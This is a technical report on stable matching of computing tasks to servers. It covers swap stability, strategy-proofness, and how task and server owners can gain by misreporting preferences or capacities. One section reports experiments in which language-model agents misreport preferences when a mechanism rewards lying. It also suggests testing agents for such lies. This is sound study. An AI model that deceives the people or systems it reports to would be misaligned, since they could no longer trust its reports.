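Suppose two servers have two slots each and accept any task. Task t1 prefers not to share a server with t2, which slows it down. Task t2 prefers to share a server with t1, because it can reuse data t1 has already loaded. If they share a server, t1 and the other server form a blocking pair. If they are on different servers, t2 and t1's server form a blocking pair. If either task is unmatched, it forms a blocking pair with a server that has a free slot. No matching is stable, even though each task takes one slot and the servers are indifferent about which tasks they get.

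A task can run much more slowly when its neighbour on the server needs the same resource. In one of Xu and Li's experiments, a machine-learning job that needed mostly processor time took about 460 seconds beside a virtual machine that used mostly memory, and about 600 seconds beside one that used mostly processor time. A web application with a large database slowed down more. The target for searching it by tag was 2 seconds, but the search took 0.42 seconds on one server and more than 19.8 seconds on the other, where its neighbour also needed a lot of memory.

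Anchor deals with part of this problem by letting owners rank servers by free processor time or memory. This ranking accounts for tasks already running on a server, but not for new tasks that the same matching run places there.

In wireless systems, the effect of tasks on one another is easy to calculate. Sun and colleagues' system for multi-access edge computing treats local processing as an extra server. Devices that upload to the same base station share its bandwidth. Let β be the energy a device would use if it had all the bandwidth. To minimise the total energy, the system gives each device a share of bandwidth proportional to √β. Each device then uses energy equal to its own √β multiplied by the sum of √β over all the devices on that server.

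A device with β = 1 uses 1 unit of energy if it uploads alone. If a device with β = 4 joins it, the square roots of their β values add up to 3, so the first device uses 3 units and the second uses 6. The second device's arrival might therefore change the first device's preference from the server to local processing.

### Swap stability

A common response is to replace ordinary stability with swap stability, also called two-sided exchange stability. A swap exchanges the servers of two tasks and leaves every other assignment unchanged. It is a blocking swap if it makes none of the four participants (the two tasks and their two servers) worse off and at least one better off. A matching is swap-stable if it has no blocking swap.

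To find a matching with no blocking swaps, the program starts from some matching, carries out a blocking swap, recalculates all the scores and repeats this until no blocking swaps remain. Sun and colleagues start from a random matching, while Xu and colleagues start from the result of a Gale–Shapley procedure. Xu and colleagues use the method to assign radio channels to devices, which interfere with each other when they share a channel.

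For example, suppose the edge server in Sun and colleagues' system holds the two devices above, and a third device with β = 1 works locally, using 5 units of energy. The second device would also use 5 units if it worked locally. Swapping the second and third devices cuts the second's energy use from 6 units to 5 and the third's from 5 to 2. The first device stays on the server, but its energy use falls from 3 to 2. Total energy use drops from 14 units to 9.

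The rule can also forbid a good swap. Suppose the second device needs 5.5 units to work locally instead of 5. All three devices would still gain from the swap, and the total would fall to 9.5. But Sun and colleagues also give the local "server" a score, which is the negative of the total energy devices spend on local work. That energy would rise from 5 to 5.5, so the score would fall and the program would not make the swap. An operator could fix this by ignoring this score, which does not represent anyone's interests.

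The search must end if every swap reduces some total, such as energy use, because there are finitely many matchings and none can recur. Without such a total, it may go on forever. This happens in the example with t1 and t2 if two more tasks, indifferent to everything, are added so that both servers are full. When t1 and t2 are together, t1 can swap with a task on the other server, and when they are apart, t2 can swap with the task beside t1. The task left worse off is never one of the two that move, so a blocking swap always exists and no matching is swap-stable.

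Xu and colleagues estimate that the work for K devices and N channels is proportional to KN + K². The K² term covers checking each pair of devices about once. But one swap can make others possible, so the program may have to go through the pairs several times.

Even when the search ends, the result can have faults that ordinary stability would rule out. Swaps never change the number of tasks on a server, so they cannot fill a free slot. In the original example, with only t1 and t2, every matching is swap-stable, although one of the tasks always prefers a different server. Sun and colleagues add a final step that returns a device to local processing if this does not raise total energy use, but no step that moves a device from local processing to the edge server. If the random start leaves every device working locally, no swap can move one there, and the edge server stays empty however much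 energy it could save.

Unlike an ordinary blocking pair, a swap must also not leave the task that loses its place worse off. The operator's faulty assignment in the report's first example is swap-stable because making way for task 1 would move task 2 from A to B, which task 2 ranks lower.

Finally, the search considers only two tasks at a time. Suppose three one-slot servers are indifferent between tasks, and each task has its second choice:

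| Task | Current server | Preference list, best first |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | A | B, A, C |
| t2 | B | C, B, A |
| t3 | C | A, C, B |

Any swap gives one task its first choice and the other its last, so the matching is swap-stable. But if t1 moves to B, t2 to C and t3 to A at the same time, all three get their first choice. The program would find that matching only if it started there or at another matching from which swaps lead to it. An operator who relies on swaps should therefore run the search from several starting points and keep the best result. The search should also check for moves into free slots.

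## Getting truthful reports from task owners

When tasks make the offers, no task can get a server it prefers by submitting a false preference list, whatever the other tasks and the servers report. Dubins and Freedman proved this in the early 1980s, as did Roth independently. Economists call such a procedure strategy-proof for the tasks. The owner of a single task can report the task's true ranking without guessing which servers will be popular.

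Under immediate acceptance, unlike deferred acceptance, a task owner can sometimes gain by submitting a false list. In the six-task example, immediate acceptance leaves t5 unmatched if its owner submits the true list, but assigns it to A if the owner falsely lists A first. Under deferred acceptance, t5 gets A with its true list.

### The menu argument

Task t's menu consists of every server that t could get by listing only that server, while all other reports stay fixed. The menu depends on the servers' rankings and capacities and on the other tasks' lists, but not on t's own list.

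The proof shows that deferred acceptance always gives task t whichever server on its menu it lists highest. It relies on the fact that every stable matching places the same tasks (the rural hospitals theorem).

1. Task t can get only servers on its menu. Suppose some list gives it server s, and t then shortens the list to s alone. The matching stays stable, because t has the only server it lists and no other list has changed. By the theorem, deferred acceptance must therefore place t, and s is the only place it can go.
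2. Suppose t lists a server s from its menu, and cut off its list just below s. If the procedure now left t unmatched, the same matching would be stable when t lists s alone, because shortening an unmatched task's list creates no blocking pair. By the theorem, t would then be unmatched whenever it listed s alone, so s would not be on the menu. With the cut-off list, t therefore gets s or a server it lists higher.
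3. Now restore the rest of the list. The matching from step 2 stays stable, because t ranks every restored server below its place. Deferred acceptance gives each task its best stable server, so t still gets s or a server it lists higher.

A true list therefore gets t the best server on its menu, and t can't do better with a false list, which gets it either a server from the same menu or none.

Dubins and Freedman's own proof traces the steps of the procedure instead. The lying student starts applying only after all the other students have been matched. They showed that if the liar applies to additional universities, all the applications and rejections that the smaller set would have caused still happen. The order of the liar's applications doesn't matter as long as the liar makes them all.

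Here is an example in which every server has one slot:

| Participant | Preference list, best first |
|---|---|
| Server A | t2, t3, t1 |
| Server B | t1, t2 |
| Server C | t3 |
| Task t1 | A, B |
| Task t2 | B, A |
| Task t3 | A, C |

When the lists are truthful, t1 and t3 apply to A, which keeps t3, and t2 applies to B. Task t1 then applies to B and displaces t2. Task t2 applies to A and displaces t3, which ends up on C. All three tasks get their second choice.

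Only C is on t3's menu. If t3 listed A alone, the same chain of moves would push it out of A and leave it unmatched. Listing A first therefore neither helps nor harms t3, but it harms the other two tasks.

### One owner with several tasks

Suppose one owner has both t1 and t3. If the owner falsely lists C as t3's first choice, t3 goes to C, t1 keeps A and t2 keeps B. Both t1 and t2 now have their first choice, and t3 has the same server as before. The owner gains from the false report because t1 gets a better server.

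Dubins and Freedman proved that, for any server capacities, task owners who misreport together cannot all get servers they strictly prefer to the ones they would get by reporting truthfully. They had expected a stronger result, that if one liar gained, another would have to lose. David Gale showed them a counterexample much like this one, in which one liar gains, the other loses nothing, and an owner who reported truthfully also gains.

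Even the stronger result would not have been enough for an owner who cares about the total value of their tasks, because such an owner may accept a loss on one task for a larger gain on another. Suppose an owner has two tasks, x and y, and servers A and B have one slot each. A ranks x above y. Task x is worth 10 on A and 8 on B, while y can run only on A, where it is also worth 10. If the owner reports truthfully, x gets A and y goes unmatched, for a total of 10. If the owner lists B first for x, then x runs on B and y runs on A, for a total of 18.

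Arribillaga, Millan and Pepa Risma (2026), in *Contractual Structure and Obvious Manipulation in Many-to-Many Matching*, study doctors who can hold posts at several hospitals. They point out that treating each post as a separate participant ignores the doctor's preferences over sets of posts and the fact that one person controls the whole report. An operator who registers each task as a separate participant makes the same simplification.

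To tell these lies safely, an owner needs to know about the other tasks' lists. If t2 never applied to A, t3 could have had A, and would lose its first choice by listing C first. Arribillaga and colleagues study what a doctor can gain by lying without knowing the other doctors' lists. They call a lie an obvious manipulation if it improves either the best or the worst outcome the doctor could get. When doctors make the offers and never want two contracts with the same hospital, no obvious manipulation exists, although a well-informed doctor may still gain by lying in particular cases. An operator can make such lies riskier by keeping each owner's lists private, but an owner with a large share of the tasks already knows much of what it needs to lie successfully.

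How much harm the lie does depends on whose preferences count. In the three-task example, it gives A its last choice instead of its first, and B its second choice instead of its first. It also leaves t3 and A as a blocking pair under the true lists, but the owner of t1 and t3 has little reason to act on that pair, because moving t3 to A would push t1 out. The operator may not mind the result if the servers' rankings only approximate its goals, but a separate owner of server A probably would.

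### False inputs

The theorem covers only the task's own list. When software computes the lists from declared data, a false declaration can also change how the servers rank the task.

A task never does worse when servers rank it higher. Suppose server s is on t's menu, so t gets s when it lists only s. If s then moves t up its ranking, that matching stays stable, because s ranks t higher than before and keeps the other tasks in the same order. By the rural hospitals theorem, t still gets s when it lists only s. Moving t up the servers' rankings can therefore add servers to t's menu but never remove one.

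*Strategic Tanking in Stable Matching Markets* (Bailey, 2026) studies participants who deliberately make themselves less attractive to some partners. Bailey proves that in one-to-one markets, nobody on the side making the offers gains by doing this. Task owners therefore have no reason to make a task look worse to the servers, but they may have good reason to make it look better.

The effect of a false input depends on which lists it changes:

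| Lists that the false input changes | Example | Effect on the task's assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task's own | A user's weights for delay, energy and cost | Never better |
| Only the servers', in the task's favour | Task size, in the system with one drone and one base station | Never worse, sometimes better |
| Both | The deadline in BARGAIN-MATCH | Better or worse |

The second row is the most troublesome. Suppose two tasks in the drone system, of 4 and 5 megabits, compete for one slot and need the same computing per bit, so the smaller one ranks higher. The owner of the larger task can win the slot by declaring 2.5 megabits. If both owners declare half their true sizes, the original order returns and neither gains on the other, but an honest third owner with a 3-megabit task falls from first place to last.

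Understating a task's size may also delay it, because a server that reserves computing power by declared size would give it too little. Exaggerating a task's urgency has no such built-in penalty. The operator could rank tasks only by data it can measure, or give each owner a fixed number of "urgent" labels per day. An owner who marks an unimportant task as urgent would then have one fewer label for a task that needs it.

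### Caps on list length

Many matching systems limit how many options a participant can list. *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025) gives examples from selective high schools in Chicago, secondary schools in Singapore, high schools in Turkey and daycare centres in Japan. It notes that such limits lead applicants to leave out places where they have little chance of being accepted.

With a cap on how many servers a task can list, truthful reporting may no longer be best. A task still gets the server on its menu that it lists highest, but it may go unmatched because none of the servers it lists is on its menu. For instance, each task in the six-task example might be allowed to list only one server. If every task lists its true first choice, A takes t1 and t3, B takes t4 and t6, and t2 and t5 go unmatched while C stays empty. Task t5 could have got A by listing it instead of B, and t2 could have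 got B by listing it instead of A.

With a cap of two entries per list, truthful lists give the same assignment as before, because no task needs its third entry to get a place. But the owners cannot know this in advance. An owner who knew their task's menu would need to list only one server. Without that knowledge, owners have to weigh the servers they want against the servers they are likely to get.

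When the list is capped, the owner has to be strategic about which servers to include, but can still safely rank them in true order. *Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems* (2025) explains that under a cap no single list is best regardless of what the others do, but putting the chosen options in a false order never helps. This follows from the menu argument, because once the owner has chosen which servers to list, the procedure gives the task the highest-listed one on its menu.

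*Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey of methods for estimating students' preferences, reports experimental evidence that people rank truthfully less often when deferred acceptance limits the length of their lists. An operator who uses short lists to save computing time therefore learns less about task owners' true preferences. If task owners use the last entry for a fallback such as the cloud, they can use the others for servers they actually want.

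The same problem arises if the operator's software shortens the lists. If it keeps only each task's ten best-scoring servers, an owner who expects all ten to be full may misstate the task's data to get a less popular server onto the list.

### When servers make the offers

If servers make the offers, task owners can gain by lying. In Gale and Shapley's smallest example, when all lists are truthful, server A makes an offer to task 2 and server B to task 1, and both tasks get their second choice. Suppose the owner of task 1 instead lists B as unacceptable. B then makes an offer to task 2, which accepts it and rejects A. A then makes an offer to task 1, and both tasks get their first choice.

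The same lie works for any task that would get a better server if tasks made the offers. The task ends its list at that server. The task-optimal matching is still stable under the shortened list, so by the rural hospitals theorem every stable matching assigns the task a server from that list. The task therefore gets that server or a better one. At least one task can gain this way whenever the two versions of the procedure give different results.

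If only one task lies when servers make the offers, it can do no better than the server it would get by telling the truth when tasks make them. Step 1 of the menu argument works for any stable matching, whichever procedure produced it, so the task can never get a server that is off its menu. Dubins and Freedman proved this in a postscript to their article.

An owner who does not know the other lists may find it hard to judge where to cut off their own, and cutting it too short can leave the task unmatched. Arribillaga and colleagues found that whether this ignorance protects against misreporting depends on the number of possible contracts. If each doctor-hospital pair has only one possible contract, no stable procedure is obviously manipulable, even one in which hospitals make the offers. If a pair has several possible contracts, obvious manipulations can appear.

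For example, suppose a server can run a task at high or low speed and prefers low, while the task's owner prefers high. If the server makes the offers, it offers low speed first, and a truthful owner accepts. If the owner falsely reports that low speed is unacceptable, the server may offer high speed instead. The owner can see, without knowing anything about the competition, that the false report improves the best possible outcome.

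Roth noted that when servers make the offers and have several slots each, truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy for either the servers or the task owners.

### How people behave when truth is best

In a typical laboratory test of deferred acceptance, each participant plays a student and receives a list of schools with a cash value for each. Everyone submits a ranking, a computer runs the procedure, and participants earn the value of the school they get. Researchers then count how many participants ranked the schools in order of cash value. Since lying cannot raise anyone's earnings, the theory predicts that everyone will either tell the truth or submit a false list that doesn't change what they earn.

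In experiments, many participants do not submit the true order. Chen and Sönmez ran an early experiment in 2006, and Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten ran one in 2024. Most such studies use university students. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reports the first laboratory experiment on school choice with parents, who make these decisions in real life. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that gave each of 542 people one of five descriptions of the procedure or its properties. Rees-Jones and Skowronek tested 1,714 medical students in 2018, just after the students had taken part in the American residency match, which uses a form of deferred acceptance.

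| Study | Participants | Truthful rankings under deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Sönmez | Laboratory subjects | About 72% |
| Cerrone and colleagues | Laboratory subjects | 45–55% |
| Freer and colleagues | Parents | 26% |
| Freer and colleagues | Students, high stakes | 26% |
| Freer and colleagues | Students, low stakes | 18% |
| Gonczarowski and colleagues | 542 people | 48–59%, depending on the description |
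| Rees-Jones and Skowronek | 1,714 medical students | 77% |

The studies used different markets, payments and instructions, so the differences between rows are weak evidence of differences between the groups. The similarity between parents and students within one study is better evidence, and suggests that the earlier results did not occur only because the subjects were students.

People behave the same way in real applications. In Hungary, applicants could list the same university programme twice, once with state funding and once without. Shorrer and Sóvágó found that some applicants left out the funded version or ranked it below the one they would have to pay for. These choices became more common when funded places became harder to get.

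Some false lists are harmless. Leaving out a server that is not on the menu changes nothing for the task, so t3 could drop A from its list and still get C. People who leave out long shots are often right that they would not have got in, but they cannot be sure, and keeping a long shot on the list would not worsen their result.

Misreporting can also have little effect on the whole assignment. Freer and colleagues compared deferred acceptance with two procedures that allow some blocking pairs in order to give students better schools. Participants often misreported under all three. Even so, deferred acceptance produced few blocking pairs, and the less stable of the other two procedures gave students better schools overall.

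### Why people misreport

The simplest explanation is that people do not understand the procedure. Gonczarowski and colleagues tested this by separating two kinds of understanding. Many participants learned to work out the result of deferred acceptance by hand, with the help of an interactive display, but this did not mean they understood why lying could not help.

A description based on the menu argument explains that a participant's own ranking doesn't affect which options are available to them, and that they get the available option they rank highest. Of the five descriptions, it had the highest average score on a test of this point, at 71%, and the lowest was 54%. It changed behaviour only a little on average, but participants who understood the point well ranked truthfully at very high rates.

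*Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions* (2022) describes the whole procedure from one participant's point of view. The first step uses everyone else's reports to find the participant's menu of possible matches, and the second picks their favourite from it. This makes it easy to see why they should tell the truth, but the paper proves that for deferred acceptance such a description must differ substantially from the usual one.

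An operator can compute task t's menu with one extra run of the procedure, leaving out t and having the servers make the offers. The menu contains every server that t could run on and that would then accept t, either in a free slot or in place of a task the server ranks lower. In the three-task example without t3, A gets t2 and B gets t1. A prefers t2 to t3, but C has a free slot, so t3's menu is C alone.

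The servers must make the offers in this run. If the tasks made them, t1 would get A, and A would seem available to t3 because it ranks t3 above t1. The server-optimal matching gives each server the best tasks it can get in any stable matching of the other tasks, so a server that would still take t after this run would take it after any of those matchings. An owner who saw the menu after the assignment could confirm that their task got the best server it could have had.

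Another explanation is that it takes a lot of reasoning to see that telling the truth is best. A procedure is obviously strategy-proof if, at every decision, the worst result of being truthful is at least as good as the best result of lying. Deferred acceptance doesn't meet this condition. In the six-task example, t6's true list is B, C, A. With that list it might go unmatched, while if it listed C first it might get C. To see that the true list is still best, the owner has to compare the results of the two lists under each possible set of reports from everyone else.

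Changing the format cannot fully solve this, because no stable procedure can be obviously strategy-proof for every possible set of rankings by the colleges, as Ashlagi and Gonczarowski proved in 2018 (cited in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, 2026). But a different format helped in an experiment by Bó and Hakimov, where students applied to one college at a time and saw each result before choosing the next. More of them applied in their true order of preference than when they submitted a list, and stable outcomes were significantly more common. However, applying in true order one college at a time is best only if the other students do the same, whereas submitting a true list is best whatever they do. The experiment is therefore only partial evidence that people need simpler reasons to tell the truth.

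People misreport even when the procedure is simple, so complexity is only part of the explanation. Under random serial dictatorship, participants take turns in a random order, and each gets the remaining option they ranked highest. In two experiments with this procedure, participants ranked truthfully only 40% and 60% of the time. Freer and colleagues also found that participants with higher cognitive ability misreported more, and that students made more obvious errors than parents. Some people probably misreport because they are trying to outwit the procedure.

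Other owners may misreport their preferences to avoid disappointment. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) models students who feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Ranking an excellent but unlikely school first raises hopes that will probably be disappointed, so a student may rank it lower or leave it out. Such a student may already understand the procedure, so a clearer description would not change their list, although it might help owners who care only about which server they get.

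### Language models as task owners

Software agents may report on behalf of task owners, so their behaviour matters too. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) ran markets in which language models played five applicants and five institutions with one place each. They tested GPT-5.2, with its reasoning setting at "none", and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They described the market as one for jobs, high schools or nursery schools, used five sets of preferences, and ran each combination of model, description and preferences 100 times.

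Hoshino and colleagues told every agent the rules and everyone's preferences, because full information makes profitable lies easiest to find. They took their instructions for deferred acceptance from the experiment by Cerrone and colleagues, and these instructions did not say that truthful reporting was best.

They also tested efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which removes some of the waste in the ordinary procedure. If an applicant temporarily holds a place at an institution, causes someone else's rejection and then loses the place, the adjusted procedure deletes that institution from the applicant's list and runs again. In the three-task example, this deletes A from t3's list and gives t1 and t2 their first choices, just as the owner's lie did. But the adjusted procedure is not strategy-proof.

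| Procedure | Is truth always best? | Language models | People in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The first two rows are averages for the two sets of preferences that allow a direct comparison with the human experiment. The comparison in the third row is looser because the instructions differed. People were more truthful under the adjusted procedure, where lying can help, than under the ordinary one, where it cannot. The language models did the opposite, which fits the theory better.

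The agents also lied when lying was useful. Under immediate acceptance they misreported often, and misreporting often got them a better partner than they would have had if everyone had told the truth. Under the adjusted procedure, lying worked less well and often left them worse off. GPT-5.2 was less truthful when the problem was presented as a job market than when it was presented as either of the two school markets, although the underlying problem was the same.

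Part of the explanation may be that the models were trained on text about these procedures. Some agents named the procedure or its dominant strategy in their reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither. An operator who uses a modified procedure cannot count on this, because an agent might recognise deferred acceptance but miss a cap or another change that makes lying advantageous.

*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) also uses language models as students, but varies how they report their preferences. In one version, a student with top priority at a school answers yes or no when asked whether that school is their favourite among those remaining. A student who says yes gets the place immediately and does not have to predict what anyone else will do.

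The markets that Hoshino and colleagues tested leave out most of the situations in which a task owner can gain. Each agent reported for one applicant, each institution had one place, and there were no list caps or false inputs. The institutions did not rank strategically, and the agents did not meet repeatedly. Preferences were fixed, so 100 runs of a setting show how consistently a model answers one problem, not how it would handle 100 different ones. Both models date from late 2025, and a model with reasoning turned on might behave differently.

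The results under immediate acceptance suggest that agents will look for a profitable lie when the rules allow one. An agent reporting for both t1 and t3 could profit from lying under ordinary deferred acceptance. An operator could test whether an agent would lie by giving it both tasks and full information, and checking whether it puts C first on t3's list.

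## Getting truthful reports from servers

When tasks make the offers, a task owner can safely report the truth. No stable procedure, whichever side makes the offers, does the same for the owner of a server with several slots. Kojima and Pathak (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, give an example with two servers and five tasks:

| Participant | Capacity | Preference list, best first |
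|---|---|---|
| Server A | 3 | t1, t2, t3, t4, t5 |
| Server B | 1 | t3, t2, t1, t4, t5 |
| Task t1 | – | B, A |
| Tasks t2, t3, t4 and t5 | – | A, B |

If all lists are truthful and the tasks do the applying, t1 applies first to B and the other four apply first to A. Server A keeps t2, t3 and t4 and rejects t5. Task t5 then applies to B, which rejects it in favor of t1.

### A lie that works under every stable procedure

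Suppose the owner of A declares t3 unacceptable and changes nothing else.

1. A rejects t3 and holds t2, t4 and t5.
2. Task t3 applies to B, which ranks it first and drops t1.
3. Task t1 applies to A, which ranks it first and drops t5.
4. Task t5 applies to B, which rejects it.

Server A ends up with t1, t2 and t4. Compared with the truthful result, it has exchanged t3 for t1, which is an improvement under any responsive preferences. Economists use the term "rejection chain" for the sequence of applications and rejections that follows when a server turns away a task. This chain benefits A because it brings an application from a better task than the one A turned away.

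Letting the servers make the offers does not help. With truthful lists, A makes offers to t1, t2 and t3, and B makes one to t3. Task t3 prefers A and rejects B. B tries t2 next, which also prefers A and rejects B. B then makes an offer to t1, which leaves A for B, and A gives the open slot to t4. This is the same matching as when the tasks apply, so it is the only stable one. With the false list, A makes offers to t1, t2 and t4, B makes one to t3, and all four tasks accept. This result is also the same as when the tasks apply.

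Each set of reports therefore has exactly one stable matching, so every stable procedure must choose it, and the lie works under all of them. Roth proved in 1985 that no stable procedure makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy for servers. His weaker 1982 theorem showed that no stable procedure makes truthful reporting best for everyone at once, but left open whether one could make it best for servers alone.

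### An unstable assignment that every server prefers

The lie also helps B, which gets its first choice, t3, instead of its third, t1. Both servers therefore prefer the new assignment to the server-optimal matching, which is the only stable matching here. The new assignment is unstable under the true lists because t3 prefers A to B and A prefers t3 to t4.

A's gain lasts only if the assignment is binding. If A later replaced t4 with t3, B's slot would open, t1 would move from A to B, and t4 could return to A, restoring the result of truthful reporting.

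Roth's own example has three servers and four tasks:

| Participant | Capacity | Preference list, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Server C | 2 | t1, t2, t3, t4 |
| Server D | 1 | t1, t2, t3, t4 |
| Server E | 1 | t3, t1, t2, t4 |
| Task t1 | – | E, C, D |
| Task t2 | – | D, C, E |
| Task t3 | – | C, E, D |
| Task t4 | – | C, D, E |

The only stable matching gives every task its first choice: C runs t3 and t4, D runs t2, and E runs t1. If C lists only t2 and t4, then C runs t2 and t4, D runs t1, and E runs t3. Servers D and E then get their first choices, and C gets its second and fourth choices instead of its third and fourth.

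C would do better still by dropping only t3 and keeping t1, its favourite. It would then get t1 and t4, but D would keep t2 and gain nothing. Roth's version, in which C also drops t1, lets one example show both that C can gain by lying and that all three servers can prefer an unstable assignment.

### Why one-slot servers are different

If every server has one slot, the two sides of the market are alike, so the theorem about tasks also applies to servers. Truthful reporting is then best for the servers when they make the offers. The operator can make truthful reporting best for either side by having that side make the offers, but it cannot do this for both sides at once.

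One-slot servers also have less to gain when the tasks make the offers. Kojima and Pathak note that such a server can profit from a false list only if it gets different tasks in different stable matchings. In the two-server example, A profits even though there is only one stable matching. *Market Power and Dropping Strategies* (Shapira, 2023) uses rejection chains to work out exactly when a participant in a one-to-one market can gain.

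Replacing A with three one-slot copies shows how larger capacities change the incentive to lie. The lie moves A's best slot from t2 to t1 and its next slot from t3 to t2, while the last slot keeps t4. Dubins and Freedman proved that a group of liars on the side making the offers cannot all gain, and here the last copy doesn't. But A still benefits from the lie, because its outcome is the total over all three slots and two of them improve.

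### Hiding capacity

A server's owner can also understate its capacity. Here is what A gets in the two-server example if its ranking is truthful and the tasks apply:

| Capacity A reports | Tasks A gets |
|---|---|
| 3 (the truth) | t2, t3, t4 |
| 2 | t2, t3 |
| 1 | t1 |

If A reports two slots, it loses t4 and gains nothing. If it reports one slot, it must also reject t3, which displaces t1 at B, and t1 then displaces t2 at A. A benefits only if t1 is worth more to it than t2, t3 and t4 together. If A earns 10 units from t1 and 4, 3 and 2 from the others, it gains one unit by hiding two slots. If it earns 6, 5 and 4 from the others, it loses five. A gains in both cases if it drops t3 from its list instead of hiding slots.

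Exaggerating capacity never pays in this model, because the server may then receive tasks it cannot run.

Sönmez (1997), in *Manipulation via capacities in two-sided matching markets*, proved that every stable procedure sometimes rewards a server for hiding capacity. A small example in Romero-Medina and Triossi's *Games with Capacity Manipulation*, based on Sönmez's paper, proves this. Server F ranks t1, t2, t3 and prefers t1 alone to t2 and t3 together. Server G ranks t3, t2, t1. Task t1 prefers G, and the other two tasks prefer F.

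| Capacity of F | Capacity of G | Stable matchings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | t2 and t3 on F, t1 on G |
| 2 | 1 | t2 and t3 on F, t1 on G; or t1 and t2 on F, t3 on G |
| 1 | 1 | t1 on F, t3 on G |

In the middle row, a procedure has to choose between two stable matchings, and either choice gives one of the servers a reason to lie. If it chooses the matching with t3 on G, G gains by hiding a slot when both servers really have two, because it gets t3 instead of t1. If it chooses the matching with t1 on G, F gains by hiding a slot when F really has two slots and G has one, because it gets t1 instead of t2 and t3.

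Which side makes the offers still matters. When tasks make the offers, hiding slots either changes nothing or leaves the server with fewer tasks, so an owner who always prefers more acceptable tasks to fewer has no reason to hide them. Many owners who earn a similar fee for each task probably have this preference.

When servers make the offers, even such an owner can gain by reporting fewer slots than it has. In Gale and Shapley's smallest example, task 1 prefers A and task 2 prefers B, while A prefers task 2 and B prefers task 1. Suppose A has two slots and B has one. A makes offers to both tasks, and B makes an offer to task 1. Task 1 accepts A and rejects B, so B makes an offer to task 2, which leaves A. A ends up with its second choice and an empty slot. If A reports only one slot, it makes an offer only to task 2, B gets task 1, and both servers get their first choice.

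Bonkoungou and Nesterov (2021) compare stable procedures by how many participants can gain from lying. Letting the tasks apply allows the most servers to gain, but the fewest participants overall, counting both tasks and servers. If servers can misreport only their capacities, letting the tasks apply is also the best choice by this measure.

### Deals made before the run

An owner can also fill a slot privately before the matching run. The task stays out of the run, and the server reports one fewer slot. Sönmez (1999), in *Can pre-arranged matches be avoided in two-sided matching markets?*, proved that no stable procedure removes the incentive for such deals.

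Suppose server A has two slots and earns 10, 6, 5 and 2 units from t1, t2, t3 and t4. Server B has one slot and ranks t3, t2 and t1 in that order. Task t1 prefers B to A, t2 and t3 prefer A to B, and t4 accepts only A. If the tasks apply to the servers and all of them take part, A gets t2 and t3 and earns 11 units, while t4 goes unmatched.

Now suppose A and t4 make a deal beforehand. Server A enters the run with one slot, keeps t2 and rejects t3. Task t3 displaces t1 at B, and t1 displaces t2 at A. Server A ends up with t1 and t4 and earns 12 units, and t4 gets a place, so both gain from the deal. If B ranks t2 first, t1 second and t3 third, the same deal is also beneficial when the servers make the offers.

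Server A could earn even more, 16 units, by entering with both slots and dropping t3 from its list. Deals are therefore most useful to owners who cannot edit their own rankings.

New York's schools did something similar before the city adopted deferred acceptance. The city's deputy chancellor said a school with room for 100 new pupils might declare 40 places and fill the other 60 outside the process. Kojima and Pathak point out that the old procedure was not stable, so this example shows only that institutions hide capacity when they expect to gain.

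Some early agreements are legitimate, such as a customer's existing contract for a particular server. Doe (2025) studies matching when some pairs are already bound to each other and must both agree to any change. His solution is the set of matches that nobody can renegotiate without breaking one of those agreements. An operator with such contracts could record them openly and subtract their slots itself, to document why capacity is reduced.

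### Why dropping tasks is enough

A server owner can reorder the list, remove tasks, understate capacity or combine these lies. In the two-server example, A has 325 possible lists and three possible capacities, so 975 possible reports. Kojima and Pathak proved that A's owner needs to consider only 32 of them. These are the truth and the dropping strategies, in which the owner declares some acceptable tasks unacceptable but keeps the true order and capacity. Under any stable procedure, some dropping strategy does at least as well as any other false report.

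A short proof uses the rural hospitals theorem. Suppose a lie gets server s a set of acceptable tasks W. Now suppose s instead reports its true capacity and lists only the tasks in W, in their true order. The matching that the lie produced is still stable, because s has every task it lists and no other list has changed. By the theorem, s fills the same number of slots in every stable matching. Since s lists only W, it gets all of W in every stable matching.

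If the lie also brought in tasks that s finds unacceptable, s leaves those off its list too. Those tasks then apply to servers further down their own lists and may displace tasks there, but this takes no tasks away from s.

For example, if A reports the order t1, t2, t5, t4, t3, it gets t1, t2 and t5. It could get the same tasks by listing only those three, and by dropping t3 alone it gets t4 instead of t5. Listing only t1 gives A the same result as reporting one slot. So an operator who verifies capacities but lets owners write their own rankings doesn't reduce what owners can gain by lying.

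The lists in the proof are risky in practice. If A lists only three tasks and has misjudged where the others will apply, it may have empty slots. Dropping only t3 is safer because it leaves four tasks on the list for three slots.

Cutting tasks only from the end of the list, which economists call truncation, is not always enough:

| Tasks on A's list | Tasks A gets |
|---|---|
| t1, t2, t3, t4, t5 | t2, t3, t4 |
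| t1, t2, t3, t4 | t2, t3, t4 |
| t1, t2, t3 | t2, t3 |
| t1, t2 | t1, t2 |
| t1 | t1 |
| t1, t2, t4, t5 | t1, t2, t4 |

To drop t3 by truncating its list, A must also drop t4 and t5, which leaves a slot empty. A one-slot server has no other slots to fill, so truncation works as well for it as any other lie. If a lie would get it some task, it can instead cut its list just below that task and get that task or a better one.

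Jaramillo, Kayı and Klijn (2014), in *On the Exhaustiveness of Truncation and Dropping Strategies in Many–to–Many Matching Markets*, extend the result about dropping to groups on one side of the market. An owner of several servers therefore does not need to reorder any of the servers' lists. Jaramillo and colleagues suggest that participants who know this will report the true order of the partners they list. An operator looking for lies should pay more attention to missing tasks than to strange rankings. The stability audit will not find these omissions because it uses the reported lists.

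### Checking whether a lie could pay

With 1,000 tasks there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to drop some of them, far too many to try. Kojima and Pathak's rejection chains make the check manageable when the tasks make the offers. The program starts from the result of the truthful run, removes some of the tasks a server holds, and follows their applications. For the two-server example, dropping one task at a time gives these results:

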